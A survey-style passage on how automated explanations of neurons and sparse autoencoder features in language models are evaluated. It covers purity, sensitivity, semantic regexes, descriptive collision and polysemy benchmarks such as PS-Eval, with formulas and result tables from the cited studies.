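The scores may also penalise explanations with several parts. For a feature that fires on "so far", "thus far" and "to date", the human explanation listed all three phrases and scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's listed only "so far" and scored 97.5%. A judge who applied the human explanation correctly would still accept every passage with "so far", so the low score probably comes from misapplying it. The human explanation also described which word in each phrase carries the activation, which may have been harder for Haiku to apply than a plain list.

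These results do not directly contradict SAGE's. The two projects used different language models, baselines and scores, and SAGE's clearest advantage was on sentences written from the explanation, which Delphi's scores do not test. On corpus text, SAGE's gain was modest and the Delphi agent had none.

### Purity and the topics an explanation omits

A test built from the explanation can't reveal a topic that the explanation leaves out. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine such a test with three others. Each produces a score that is normally between 0 and 1:

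- Clarity uses passages that a language model writes from the explanation, with passages from natural text as controls. It equals $|2\,\text{AUC} - 1|$, so an AUC of 0.5 gives 0 and a perfect AUC gives 1.
- Responsiveness uses the same formula, but all the passages come from natural text. A language model rates whether each one expresses the concept, and the test discards the partial matches.
- Purity uses the same rated passages to check whether strong activations belong only to the concept.
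- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept.

To compute purity, one ranks the passages by activation and lowers a threshold $j$ from the top. Let $r_j$ be the share of all concept passages that lie above the threshold, and $p_j$ the share of passages above the threshold that express the concept. Then

$$\text{Purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

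This is the average precision of the feature as a detector of the concept. As a measure of the explanation, though, $p_j$ is closer to recall, because it is the share of strongly activating passages that the explanation covers. Purity can therefore reveal a topic that the explanation misses.

Faithfulness compares $R_0$, the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, with $R_{\max}$, the highest share at any of the other settings:

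$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\,0)}{1 - R_0}$$

The evaluation rates 500 natural passages per feature, 50 with the strongest activations and 450 from lower ranges. Suppose the three-topic feature fires equally strongly on all its topics, so that the top 50 contain 30 passages about time, 15 about encryption and five about weddings. Suppose also that the other 450 are inactive. A perfect rater would then give these scores:

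| Explanation | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Units of time" | About 1 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Vague explanation | Near 0 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| "Units of time, encryption or weddings" | About 1 | 1 | 1 |

The explanation "units of time" omits two of the feature's topics, which lowers purity but barely affects clarity or responsiveness. Low purity alone doesn't identify this error, because the vague explanation also has low purity. But the vague explanation has low responsiveness too, because much of the text it covers doesn't activate the feature.

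The third row also means that purity does not measure polysemanticity. Puri and colleagues state that a feature may encode several unrelated topics as long as the description names all of them. Purity can also be high when a description omits topics. If passages about time activated the three-topic feature more strongly than the other passages, they would fill the top of the ranking, and the description "units of time" would have a purity of 1.

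A neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a real example. The candidate-ranking method used as a baseline for PRISM described it as responding to names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". This description had a simulation score of 0.77 and scored well on clarity and responsiveness, but its purity was close to zero. The neuron also responds to the word "is" in certain contexts and to some patterns in code. A description based on "is" had much higher purity but lower clarity and responsiveness. Neither description covers everything that activates the neuron, so one that combines all three components would be the natural next one to test.

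The same scores help with the disagreement over whether SAE features are easier to explain than neurons. Puri and colleagues compared 1,000 random features with 1,000 random neurons from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using one-pass explanations from their own pipeline.

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
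| SAE, 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

PRISM found that explanations of neurons do better than those of SAE features on passages written for the test, while Paulo and colleagues found that explanations of the smaller SAE's features do better on natural passages. The type of test passage can therefore account for at least part of the disagreement. Puri and colleagues attribute the low clarity of SAE features to explanations that are close to the concept but too imprecise to produce examples of it. For example, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" had the explanation "belt". Features in a larger SAE are narrower still, so a slightly inaccurate explanation is more likely to fail.

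### Features that miss similar text

Low clarity can also be the feature's fault. An explanation may describe the activating passages correctly while the feature ignores other passages of exactly the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two causes by leaving out the explanation. GPT-4.1 mini reads 15 short activating passages and writes new ones that share their common traits and vary in the same ways. Sensitivity is the share of the $n$ new texts on which the feature fires:

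$$\text{Sensitivity}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_k) > 0]$$

Here $f_i(x_k)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on new text $x_k$, and $n$ is 10.

The main study used an SAE with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. Among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this work as finding poor sensitivity in most interpretable features, but these figures do not support that.

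People also checked whether features failed to fire because of flaws in the generated texts. Rating blind, they judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. The features had therefore failed to fire on text that looked the same to a reader, which can happen when a more specific feature has absorbed part of a broader one.

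Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Both ranges may overstate the average for SAE features in general, because the study excluded rare features and those that often stopped firing when their passages were shortened. These filters removed 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest.

A feature with low sensitivity covers less than the concept its passages seem to share, so the explanation needs an exception or narrower wording. When purity is low but responsiveness is high, the feature covers more than the explanation names, so the explanation needs another component. A feature can have high sensitivity without being monosemantic. Given the three-topic feature's passages, for example, the generator would probably write new texts about time, encryption and weddings, all of which would activate the feature.

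### Concepts that no test sentence contains

An agent's tests depend on the concepts it proposes, which depend on the passages it starts from. If the three-topic feature fires most strongly on time, SAGE's first ten passages may all be about time. An agent could then confirm "units of time" on every sentence it writes and have no reason to try encryption. The boundary prompts in Liu and colleagues' test would not help much, because they stay close to the hypothesis. The feature would stay inactive on sentences about distance or weight, as the hypothesis predicts, and the explanation would score 100%.

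The same problem occurs on a smaller scale. EleutherAI pointed out that a generator writing tests for its "stop" feature might use only "don't" and never "won't".

DAFI has a tool that relies less on the agent's hypotheses. It inserts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which tokens activate the feature. For the three-topic feature, words such as "encrypt" and "bride" would appear in the results even if no hypothesis had mentioned them. On 100 Gemma features, explanations that started from these tokens scored 88.5% after revision, compared with 91.4% for those that started from Neuronpedia's passages. A template this short can't activate a feature that needs a longer phrase or a particular context.

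Another remedy is to return to the corpus after the loop ends. Passages that activate the feature but match none of the accepted hypotheses are evidence of a missing component, and the agent can use them to write its next hypothesis. This also works for features that respond to phrases or context, although a judge must compare each passage with the hypotheses.

Sentences written for a test can also differ from the text on which a feature normally fires. *SAEExplainer* asks for natural, grammatically correct English sentences of 15 to 30 words. The additional tests that SAGE's reviewer requests should be only three to ten words long. Neither format suits one of the Gemma features that Puri and colleagues examined, which responds to strings of random letters and numbers. Their prompt for written passages asks for variety in length, style and structure, and its examples include text with typing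 errors.

A short sentence may contain the right words but lack the necessary context, since a feature's activation on a token can depend on everything before it. In about 30% of the texts from the sensitivity study, five or fewer tokens came before the word that was supposed to activate the feature. These texts failed more often than those with a longer lead-in. Tian and colleagues examined all eight features that had a sensitivity of zero despite a high interpretability score. They suspect that three of them scored zero because the generated texts began too abruptly.

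## Explanations written in a formal language

The explanations in the earlier sections are ordinary sentences, or lists of sentences, which a judge can interpret in more than one way. For example, "locking in code" doesn't specify whether the feature fires on the exact word "lock", on other forms of it, or on anything with the same meaning. An explainer using a formal language has to specify which.

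### Logical formulas for neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, explained neurons with logical formulas that join simple concepts by AND, OR and NOT. One neuron in an image model, for example, fires on "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The model recognises scenes, and the test photographs came with pixel-by-pixel labels for 1,105 concepts. A neuron counted as active on the pixels in the top 0.5% of its activations. If $N$ is the set of active pixels and $L$ the set that satisfies the formula, the score is the intersection over union:

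$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|N \cap L|}{|N \cup L|}$$

If the score is computed over passages instead of pixels, "units of time" would score 600/1,000 = 0.6 for the three-topic feature, and the vague explanation would score 1,000/201,000, or about 0.005. This score therefore doesn't reward vagueness the way balanced accuracy on random negatives does.

Testing every possible formula would take too long, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search, which repeatedly adds one concept to each of the ten best formulas and keeps the ten best results. Raising the maximum length from one concept to ten increased the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, so even the long formulas left most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

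The other 69% show why the number of terms in a formula doesn't equal the number of concepts. One neuron had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but the labels didn't include vertical rails, so the formula listed examples of that one concept instead.

Later work on image models has addressed other weaknesses. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, find a separate formula for each range of a neuron's activations, because the strongest activations give only a partial view of the neuron's behavior. They also warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, develop a search that always finds the best formula, and report that beam search misses it in 10–40% of cases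 where concepts overlap. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the human labels with labels from other models, so users can add their own concepts.

### The syntax of a semantic regex

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that programs use to search text. The October 2025 paper *Semantic Regexes* extends regexes with patterns for meaning, so an explainer can describe a language model's features without a fixed list of labelled concepts. Its team, from MIT and Apple, surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added elements to the language that captured recurring patterns.

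The language has three primitives:

- `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact string "color".
- `[:lexeme color:]` matches any form of the word, such as "colors" or "coloring".
- `[:field color:]` matches anything in the category, such as "red" or "blue".

Modifiers combine or restrict them:

- A context limits a pattern to one subject. `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies".
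- Two patterns in sequence match only if the second directly follows the first.
- A vertical bar between two patterns means that either one is enough. This is called alternation.
- A question mark makes a pattern optional. `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

One GPT-2 feature has the explanation `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, which means any form of "expect" followed by "to". Another has `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, a time of day followed by "p.m." Both features are compositions, since neither part is enough alone. The three-topic feature is a union, so its explanation is an alternation:

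```
[:field unit of time:]|[:field encryption:]|[:field wedding:]
```

The language can therefore express both the "or" between components and the "and" within one. Unlike Mu and Andreas's formulas, it has no NOT, so it can't express exceptions, such as words that start with S other than "short". An accurate explanation may need an exception when absorption has left a gap in a feature.

The language also allows vague explanations, because a field can contain any phrase. For example, `[:field planning and arrangements:]` is a valid semantic regex, but a judge still has to decide what it covers, as with an ordinary sentence.

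### Accuracy compared with ordinary sentences

GPT-4o mini writes each semantic regex from a prompt containing a definition of the language, four worked examples and the ten passages that activate the feature most. Each passage is 32 tokens long, with the strongly activating tokens marked. The model's instructions are to find the simplest pattern that occurs across all the passages. None of the worked examples contains an alternation, so the prompt does little to encourage the model to report a union.

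The team compared semantic regexes with two kinds of sentence. They used 100 features from each layer, taken from SAEs for GPT-2 Small (24,576 features per layer) and Gemma 2 2B (16,000 and 65,000). GPT-4o mini was also the judge. The table gives the average scores for semantic regexes and for the better kind of sentence, which follows Paulo and colleagues' method.

| SAE and format | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
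|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, sentence | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 Small, regex | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Gemma, 16,000, sentence | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Gemma, 16,000, regex | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Gemma, 65,000, sentence | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Gemma, 65,000, regex | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

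*Semantic Regexes* describes regexes and sentences as on par, which is generous to the regexes, since the sentences have the higher average in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The claim rests on a test of whether the regexes are worse by less than 5%, which they passed in only five cases, three of them for clarity. Compared with the other kind of sentence, which follows OpenAI's 2023 method, the regexes had much higher clarity but again lower purity.

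The regexes seem too narrow, since they have roughly the same clarity as the sentences but lower purity. Text written from them activates the feature about as often, but they cover fewer of the passages that activate it strongly. The format may not be the only cause, because the explainer received 20 passages for each sentence and only 10 for each regex. For the three-topic feature, even a random draw of 10 activating passages would have a 35% chance of containing none about weddings, compared with 12% for 20 passages.

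The judge could also have misread an unfamiliar language, and the team observed such errors. But when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o mini as explainer and judge on 520 GPT-2 features, purity was still higher for sentences (0.86) than for regexes (0.74). The negatives were random passages, which favour broad explanations, so negatives more similar to the activating passages might narrow the gap.

The regexes are shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 for the shorter kind of sentence and 139 for the longer kind, which is the better of the two. They are also more consistent. The explainer wrote five explanations for each of five features in every layer of GPT-2 Small, using different samples of activating passages. Two explanations of the same feature were identical 33.6% of the time for regexes, 12.2% for the shorter sentences and never for the longer ones. This test counts any rewording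 as a difference, so the longer sentences were bound to do badly. The comparison with the shorter sentences is fairer, though those too may have differed only in wording.

A small user study tested whether people understand the regexes. It had 24 AI experts, and about six of them saw each explanation. For each explanation they saw, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. Regexes scored at least as high as sentences on 9 of the 12 features. If the two formats were equally good, one of them would still win at least 9 of the 12 features about 15% of the time.

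The sentence explaining the "expected to" feature added that the phrase indicates anticipation, so one participant offered a sentence about the phrase's meaning as a near miss, and it activated the feature strongly. But `[:field days of the week:]` led many people to write a single word such as "Monday", which activated its feature only slightly. The longer explanation mentioned specific events, so people wrote fuller phrases, which activated the feature more strongly.

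### Complexity and the number of concepts

A fixed syntax makes explanations easy to count and compare. The team measures complexity by how many components a regex has (symbols, lexemes, fields and contexts) and how abstract they are. The primitives range from symbols, the least abstract, to fields, the most abstract.

With 1,000 features per layer, the average number of components rises with depth in GPT-2 Small and in both Gemma SAEs. The share of regexes with a single primitive falls, while sequences and alternations become more common. Lexemes also become rarer and fields more common. This fits earlier findings that later layers represent more complex things. The measure needs no further experiments once the explanations exist.

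A long pattern can describe one narrow concept and a short one can describe two, so a pattern's complexity doesn't measure the feature's polysemanticity. The last column of the table gives the number of concepts each feature carries, assuming for the first five rows that the pattern describes the feature correctly.

| Pattern | Components | Alternatives | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a", an optional colour, then a flower | 3 | 1 | 1 |
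| Two colours joined by "and" or "or" | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| "fruit" or "Fruit" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Clothing, or the name Ernest | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Units of time, encryption or weddings | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Planning and arrangements, for the three-topic feature | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The fourth pattern is the paper's own example of a simple polysemantic feature. It has fewer components than the flower pattern but twice as many concepts. Counting alternatives works better than counting components, but it still treats "fruit" and "Fruit" as two concepts. The explainer sometimes writes both because the language doesn't specify whether a symbol ignores capitals. The last row shows the opposite error, where a union of concepts is counted as one because it is written as a single field.

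The rise in alternations with depth is therefore weak evidence that later features carry more concepts. Some alternatives may be instances of one category, as with the vertical rails, or different inputs that have the same effect on the output. One could check for this by comparing the alternatives' meanings, as PRISM does when it scores the similarity of its five explanations, or by testing the feature on other text that fits a category containing all of them.

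A complex regex can also mean that the explainer failed. *Semantic Regexes* says the language does not solve polysemanticity, and reports that heavily mixed features often lead to incoherent patterns, such as a long alternation of "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow. It suggests combining the language with a method like PRISM. The explainer would then write a pattern for each cluster of passages, and an alternation would join the patterns.

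### When many features share one explanation

Descriptive collision, where several features share one explanation, is the reverse of polysemanticity. The term comes from *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026). Of the 722 human-annotated features in that study, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature. There are only 235 different labels, and 101 features are labeled "plural nouns". Most labels belong to a single feature, but the common ones cover so many that a randomly chosen feature shares its label with about 21 others on average.

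McCann also measures how much a label tells the reader about which feature it belongs to. If there are $N$ features and label $a$ applies to $n_a$ of them, a label provides on average

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

bits of information. Picking out one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" accounts for 0.93 of these missing bits.

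Some of this ambiguity is harmless. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 sites, each a specific component of one layer, and a model may well represent the same concept at several depths. Knowing the site as well as the label would leave between five and six candidates on average instead of 101. Labels that repeat within one site are harder to justify. Ten features at a single site are labelled "she", and nine at another are labelled "promotes plural verb forms".

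McCann expects different features to receive the same machine-written label at least as often, because automated explainers are given fewer passages than these annotators were. But this set of features may overstate the problem for a whole SAE. The fifteen most common labels in this set all concern grammatical number or the pronouns "he" and "she", and features from such a narrow area are more likely to share a label than features chosen at random.

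*SAEExplainer* reports a collision rate for machine-written explanations but uses a different measure. It counts a collision when features with very different directions have explanations with similar meanings, even if the wording differs. For 2,000 features from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 6.66% for those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the same site. These figures can't be compared with McCann's 82.1%, but they show that the rate depends heavily on the explainer.

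### Whether more detail separates features

*SAEExplainer*'s explanations had the lowest rate, 3.74%, and are more detailed. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "Technical terms related to web development and design" and another, with a very different direction, as technical terms related to databases and software development. *SAEExplainer* names HTML and CSS styling for the first and database seeding and migration code for the second. In the two Llama layers tested, 58% and 52% of the sentences written from its explanations activated the feature, compared with 34% and 28% for Neuronpedia's, which suggests that the extra detail is accurate. The collision measure favours *SAEExplainer* because its explainer receives the feature's direction as input, while Neuronpedia's explainers work from activating text.

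Mu and Andreas's formulas show a much larger effect. When each formula was a single concept, only 42% of the labels belonged to just one neuron. With up to three concepts the share was 97%, and with up to ten it was 100%. These figures imply that about 84% of neurons shared a label with one concept and about 6% with up to three. But many of the new labels differ very little. "Sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" count as different formulas, although both describe bathroom fittings. Extra detail makes an exact match less likely, even if it is noise.

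No one has measured whether semantic regexes reduce collision between features that really differ. They can express some of the distinctions that short labels leave out. For example, annotators noted that some "plural nouns" features fire in algebra and others in scientific text, and a context modifier could add that to the label. Annotators also noted that some features predict "are" or "were", which a semantic regex can't express because it describes the input, not the effect on the output. The instruction to use as few components as possible also discourages detail. One feature that fires on famous musicians' names has the regex `[:field musician:]`, which would fit a feature for "guitarist" equally well.

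The format may produce more identical labels, which helps when the features are the same. Two Gemma features in different layers both fire on the token "Advertisement". Their sentence explanations differ slightly, but both have the regex `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, so a search for matching labels would find the duplicates. McCann proposes dividing an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share it, which would halve the score of this correct explanation. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by adding an irrelevant word.

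McCann's other proposal, discrimination scoring, tests the explanation against activations instead of wording. For each feature $f$, it finds the $k$ features that fire on the most similar sets of passages. For each of these neighbours $g$, it takes a passage $t^+$ on which only $f$ fires and a passage $t^-$ on which only $g$ fires, and asks a judge how likely $f$ is to fire on each, given its explanation. The score is

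$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right]$$

where $J$ is the judge's estimate. "Plural nouns" would score about 0.5 if it described both features equally well, and an irrelevant extra word wouldn't help. McCann suggests eight neighbours with four pairs of passages each, which costs roughly 32 times as much as detection scoring, and has not yet tried it.

The definition also doesn't cover cases where the neighbour never fires alone. Suppose the same SAE also has a feature that fires on exactly the 600 passages about time. One-sentence explanations could label both this feature and the three-topic feature "units of time", but every passage that activates the time feature also activates the three-topic feature, so $t^-$ doesn't exist. Passages on which neither feature fires could take its place. "Units of time" would then fail as an explanation of the three-topic feature, because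 the judge would have no reason to expect activation on encryption or weddings, while the full alternation would pass.

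## Tests with words that have several meanings

The tests so far mostly rely on a language model's judgement of which texts belong together, because nobody has a list of the concepts a feature carries. Words with several meanings partly make up for this, because human annotators can say whether two sentences use a word in the same sense. For example, "space" has different meanings in a sentence about astronauts and a sentence about teeth. If SAE features stand for single meanings, the word should activate different features in these two sentences. Linguists call such words polysemous, which is distinct from "polysemantic", the term for a neuron or feature that responds to several concepts.

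### How PS-Eval compares features

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a benchmark called PS-Eval. The benchmark contains 1,112 pairs of sentences from an existing dataset, Word-in-Context. Both sentences in a pair contain the same target word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. Every target word is a single token in GPT-2 Small.

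The model reads each sentence followed by the start of a definition, such as "The space between his teeth. The space means". The added phrase repeats the word after the whole sentence, which helps because GPT-2 reads from left to right. At the first "space" it has not yet reached "between his teeth", so it can't know which sense applies. The team takes the SAE's most active feature on the target word and checks whether it is the same for both sentences of the pair:

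| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest feature | True positive | False positive |
| Different strongest features | False negative | True negative |

Here, recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same strongest feature. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different strongest features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same strongest feature in which the word has the same meaning.

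Some of the labels are debatable. One pair in the published data, *Wic data for SAE Eval*, contains "The solution took three hours" and a sentence about a peaceful solution, and is labeled as using "solution" in different senses. The first sentence could just as well be about a negotiation, so even a perfect SAE might fail on this pair.

### Why a random SAE gets the highest specificity

Suppose an SAE's strongest feature were chosen at random from 24,576 features each time. Two choices would match about once in 24,576 tries, so specificity would be 99.996% and recall 0.004%. The paper gives an even smaller chance of a match because it divides by the number of possible pairs of features, but the conclusion is the same. This SAE would separate nearly every pair of senses without containing any information about meaning. Minegishi and colleagues therefore warn against reading specificity alone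 and recommend accuracy or F1 as a single score.

At the opposite extreme, an SAE whose strongest feature was the same for every word would have 100% recall and 50% precision, which gives a misleadingly high F1 of 0.667. Accuracy is 50% for both useless SAEs, so it is safer than F1.

The warning also applies to two of the paper's own findings. Specificity starts to rise at about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers, and it is higher for SAEs trained on the output of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The paper concludes that depth and attention help the model distinguish senses. But the attention SAE also had a lower F1 than the others, and a more random choice of features would raise specificity and lower F1 too. The finding would be more convincing if accuracy had also risen.

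### Results by size and type

A larger dictionary helps up to a point. The table gives the accuracy of SAEs that Minegishi and colleagues trained on two layers of GPT-2 Small:

| Features | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 60.1% | 49.8% |
| 12,288 | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| 24,576 | 65.9% | 63.7% |
| 49,152 | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| 98,304 | 65.8% | 66.9% |

With 1,112 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the last two or three sizes can't be ranked with confidence. Even the best SAE gets a third of the pairs wrong.

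The comparison of SAE types is harder to interpret. The original type, which uses a sparsity penalty, has the highest F1:

| SAE type | F1, layer 4 | F1, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 0.762 | 0.751 |
| JumpReLU, threshold starting at 0.001 | 0.667 | 0.620 |
| JumpReLU, threshold starting at 0.0001 | 0.659 | 0.614 |
| Top-k, k = 384 | 0.655 | 0.599 |
| Top-k, k = 192 | 0.617 | 0.632 |
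| Top-k, k = 96 | 0.649 | 0.620 |
| Same strongest feature for every word | 0.667 | 0.667 |

None of the newer SAE types beats the last row. On layer 4, the first JumpReLU SAE has a recall of 99.5% and a precision of 50%, so it gives the same strongest feature to almost every pair, whether or not the word's meaning is the same. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity does not necessarily produce features that separate meanings.

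However, their SAE with the sparsity penalty had 531 active features per token, and their JumpReLU SAEs had over 700, several times the usual number for a top-k SAE. By default, the SAEs were also trained on the Word-in-Context data rather than general text. The ranking may therefore not hold for the SAEs that people actually use. Some of the published scores are also inconsistent. On layer 4, the F1 and recall of the SAE with the sparsity penalty imply an accuracy of about 72%, but the comparison by size gives 66% for what seem to be the same settings.

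The team also tested public SAEs for three models. The middle columns show how often the two sentences of a pair had the same strongest feature:

| Model | When the meaning is the same | When it differs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

In the last two models, the strongest feature gives almost no information about whether the meanings match. But these SAEs may represent the difference in another feature. Suppose "bank" activates one feature for the word itself and a weaker one for either finance or rivers, depending on the sentence. The SAE has separated the meanings, but PS-Eval counts an error because the feature for the word is the strongest in both sentences. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest comparing all the active features instead.

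PS-Eval can also count a pair as correct for the wrong reason. To see what the strongest features represent, the team listed the output tokens that each one promotes. For "space", the tokens are "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" in the first sentence and "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated" in the second, which fit the word's two meanings. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the list begins with "oons" and "istics" and also contains "park". These tokens complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark", so the feature seems to respond to the letters "ball", although the team links "park" to a social gathering. PS-Eval still counts the pair as correct because a different feature is strongest for the ball that rolls into a pocket.

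### The same word or the same meaning

If a feature fires on "bank" in passages about loans and in passages about rivers, it may be responding to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that common measures mistake such cases for two unrelated concepts in one neuron. They compared how much a shared word and a shared meaning each contribute to the similarity of neuron activations, using 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus with human sense labels. Their sentence pairs fall into four groups:

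| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money), "bank" (money) | "bank" (money), "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (money), "lender" | "bank" (money), an unrelated word |

Let $S$ be the average cosine similarity of the activations on the target words in each group. The lexical contribution ratio is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - S_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{S_{\text{both same}} - S_{\text{both different}}}$$

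Suppose a shared word adds $f$ to the similarity, a shared meaning adds $m$, and the two effects are additive, which roughly holds in the data. Then $R = (f-m)/(f+m)$, and the word's share of the total effect is $f/(f+m) = (1+R)/2$. An $R$ of 0 means word and meaning matter equally, and an $R$ of 0.3 means the word accounts for 65% of the total effect.

| Model | $R$, first layer | $R$, lowest layer | Word's share at the lowest |
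|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 65% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.75 | 0.27 | 64% |
| BERT-base | 0.66 | 0.21 | 60% |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.69 | 0.25 | 63% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 64% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 63% |

Ait Hou and Hwa tested nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, and $R$ stayed above zero in every layer of every model. $R$ averaged 0.45 in LLaMA-2-70B, the largest. The ratio generally falls with depth as the model resolves the word's meaning, although in ELECTRA it rises again to 0.54 in the last layer.

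Part of the effect could come from where the activations were read. Ait Hou and Hwa used the target word in its original position, and seven of the nine models process text from left to right. In "The space between his teeth", the words that show which sense is meant come after "space", so they can't affect its activations in these models. This can't be the whole explanation, because BERT and ELECTRA process the entire sentence at once and still show the effect. But BERT has the lowest ratio in the table, so repeating the word after the sentence, as PS-Eval does, would probably reduce the ratio in the other models.

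Among neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. This figure may overstate the score's error, because it applies only to ambiguous words and needs to be compared with a base rate. About 60% of the sentence pairs in the study share a word by design, so if the activating pairs came from this set, a neuron that fired at random would reach much the same figure. Ait Hou and Hwa propose a correction that subtracts an estimate of the word's contribution from the score. With this correction, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 are no longer flagged, which they call a conservative lower bound.

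### Features that do not separate senses

Ait Hou and Hwa applied the same idea to SAEs. They call a feature sense-blind for a word if it fires on both senses with similar strength, meaning that the two average activations differ by less than half a standard deviation. The table shows how many features were active on a typical word in GPT-2, and what share of them was sense-blind:

| Layer | Active, 32,000 features | Sense-blind, 32,000 features | Sense-blind, 128,000 features |
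|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

Quadrupling the number of features barely changed the result, and the larger SAE did slightly worse in four of the five layers. In SAEs with 65,000 features for Pythia-410M, the share was between 19% and 36%. PS-Eval found that larger dictionaries help, but it tests only the strongest feature. A larger dictionary could make a sense-specific feature the strongest while the sense-blind features remain active, but more weakly.

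These percentages are averages over words, so a feature that fires on many words counts once for each of them. They therefore don't show that up to a third of an SAE's dictionary is sense-blind. A label for a single word is also uncertain, because each sense had only about ten sentences. If a feature responded equally to both senses, its measured responses would still differ by at least half a standard deviation about a quarter of the time.

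A sense-blind feature doesn't necessarily respond to a word's form. A feature that fires on every noun, or on every word near the start of a sentence, also fires on both senses of "bank". Units that look sense-blind individually may still carry information about the sense as a group. In one experiment with GPT-2, a classifier that used only sense-blind neurons identified the sense 42% of the time, which is near chance. But on another dataset, the least selective neurons reached 84%, compared with 90% for the most selective ones.

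### What does feature 5132 respond to?

The most striking example is feature 5132 in the smaller GPT-2 SAE for layer 8, which Neuronpedia lists as a top-k SAE. The feature fires on 47.5% of the inputs and is sense-blind for 232 of the test words, including "foot", "church", "kick", "dance", "win" and "cell". Words in this layer have an average of 2.7 sense-blind features each, which gives about 1,100 word-feature pairs across the 407 words. Feature 5132 alone would account for about a fifth of these pairs, so a few features like it could produce most of the layer's total.

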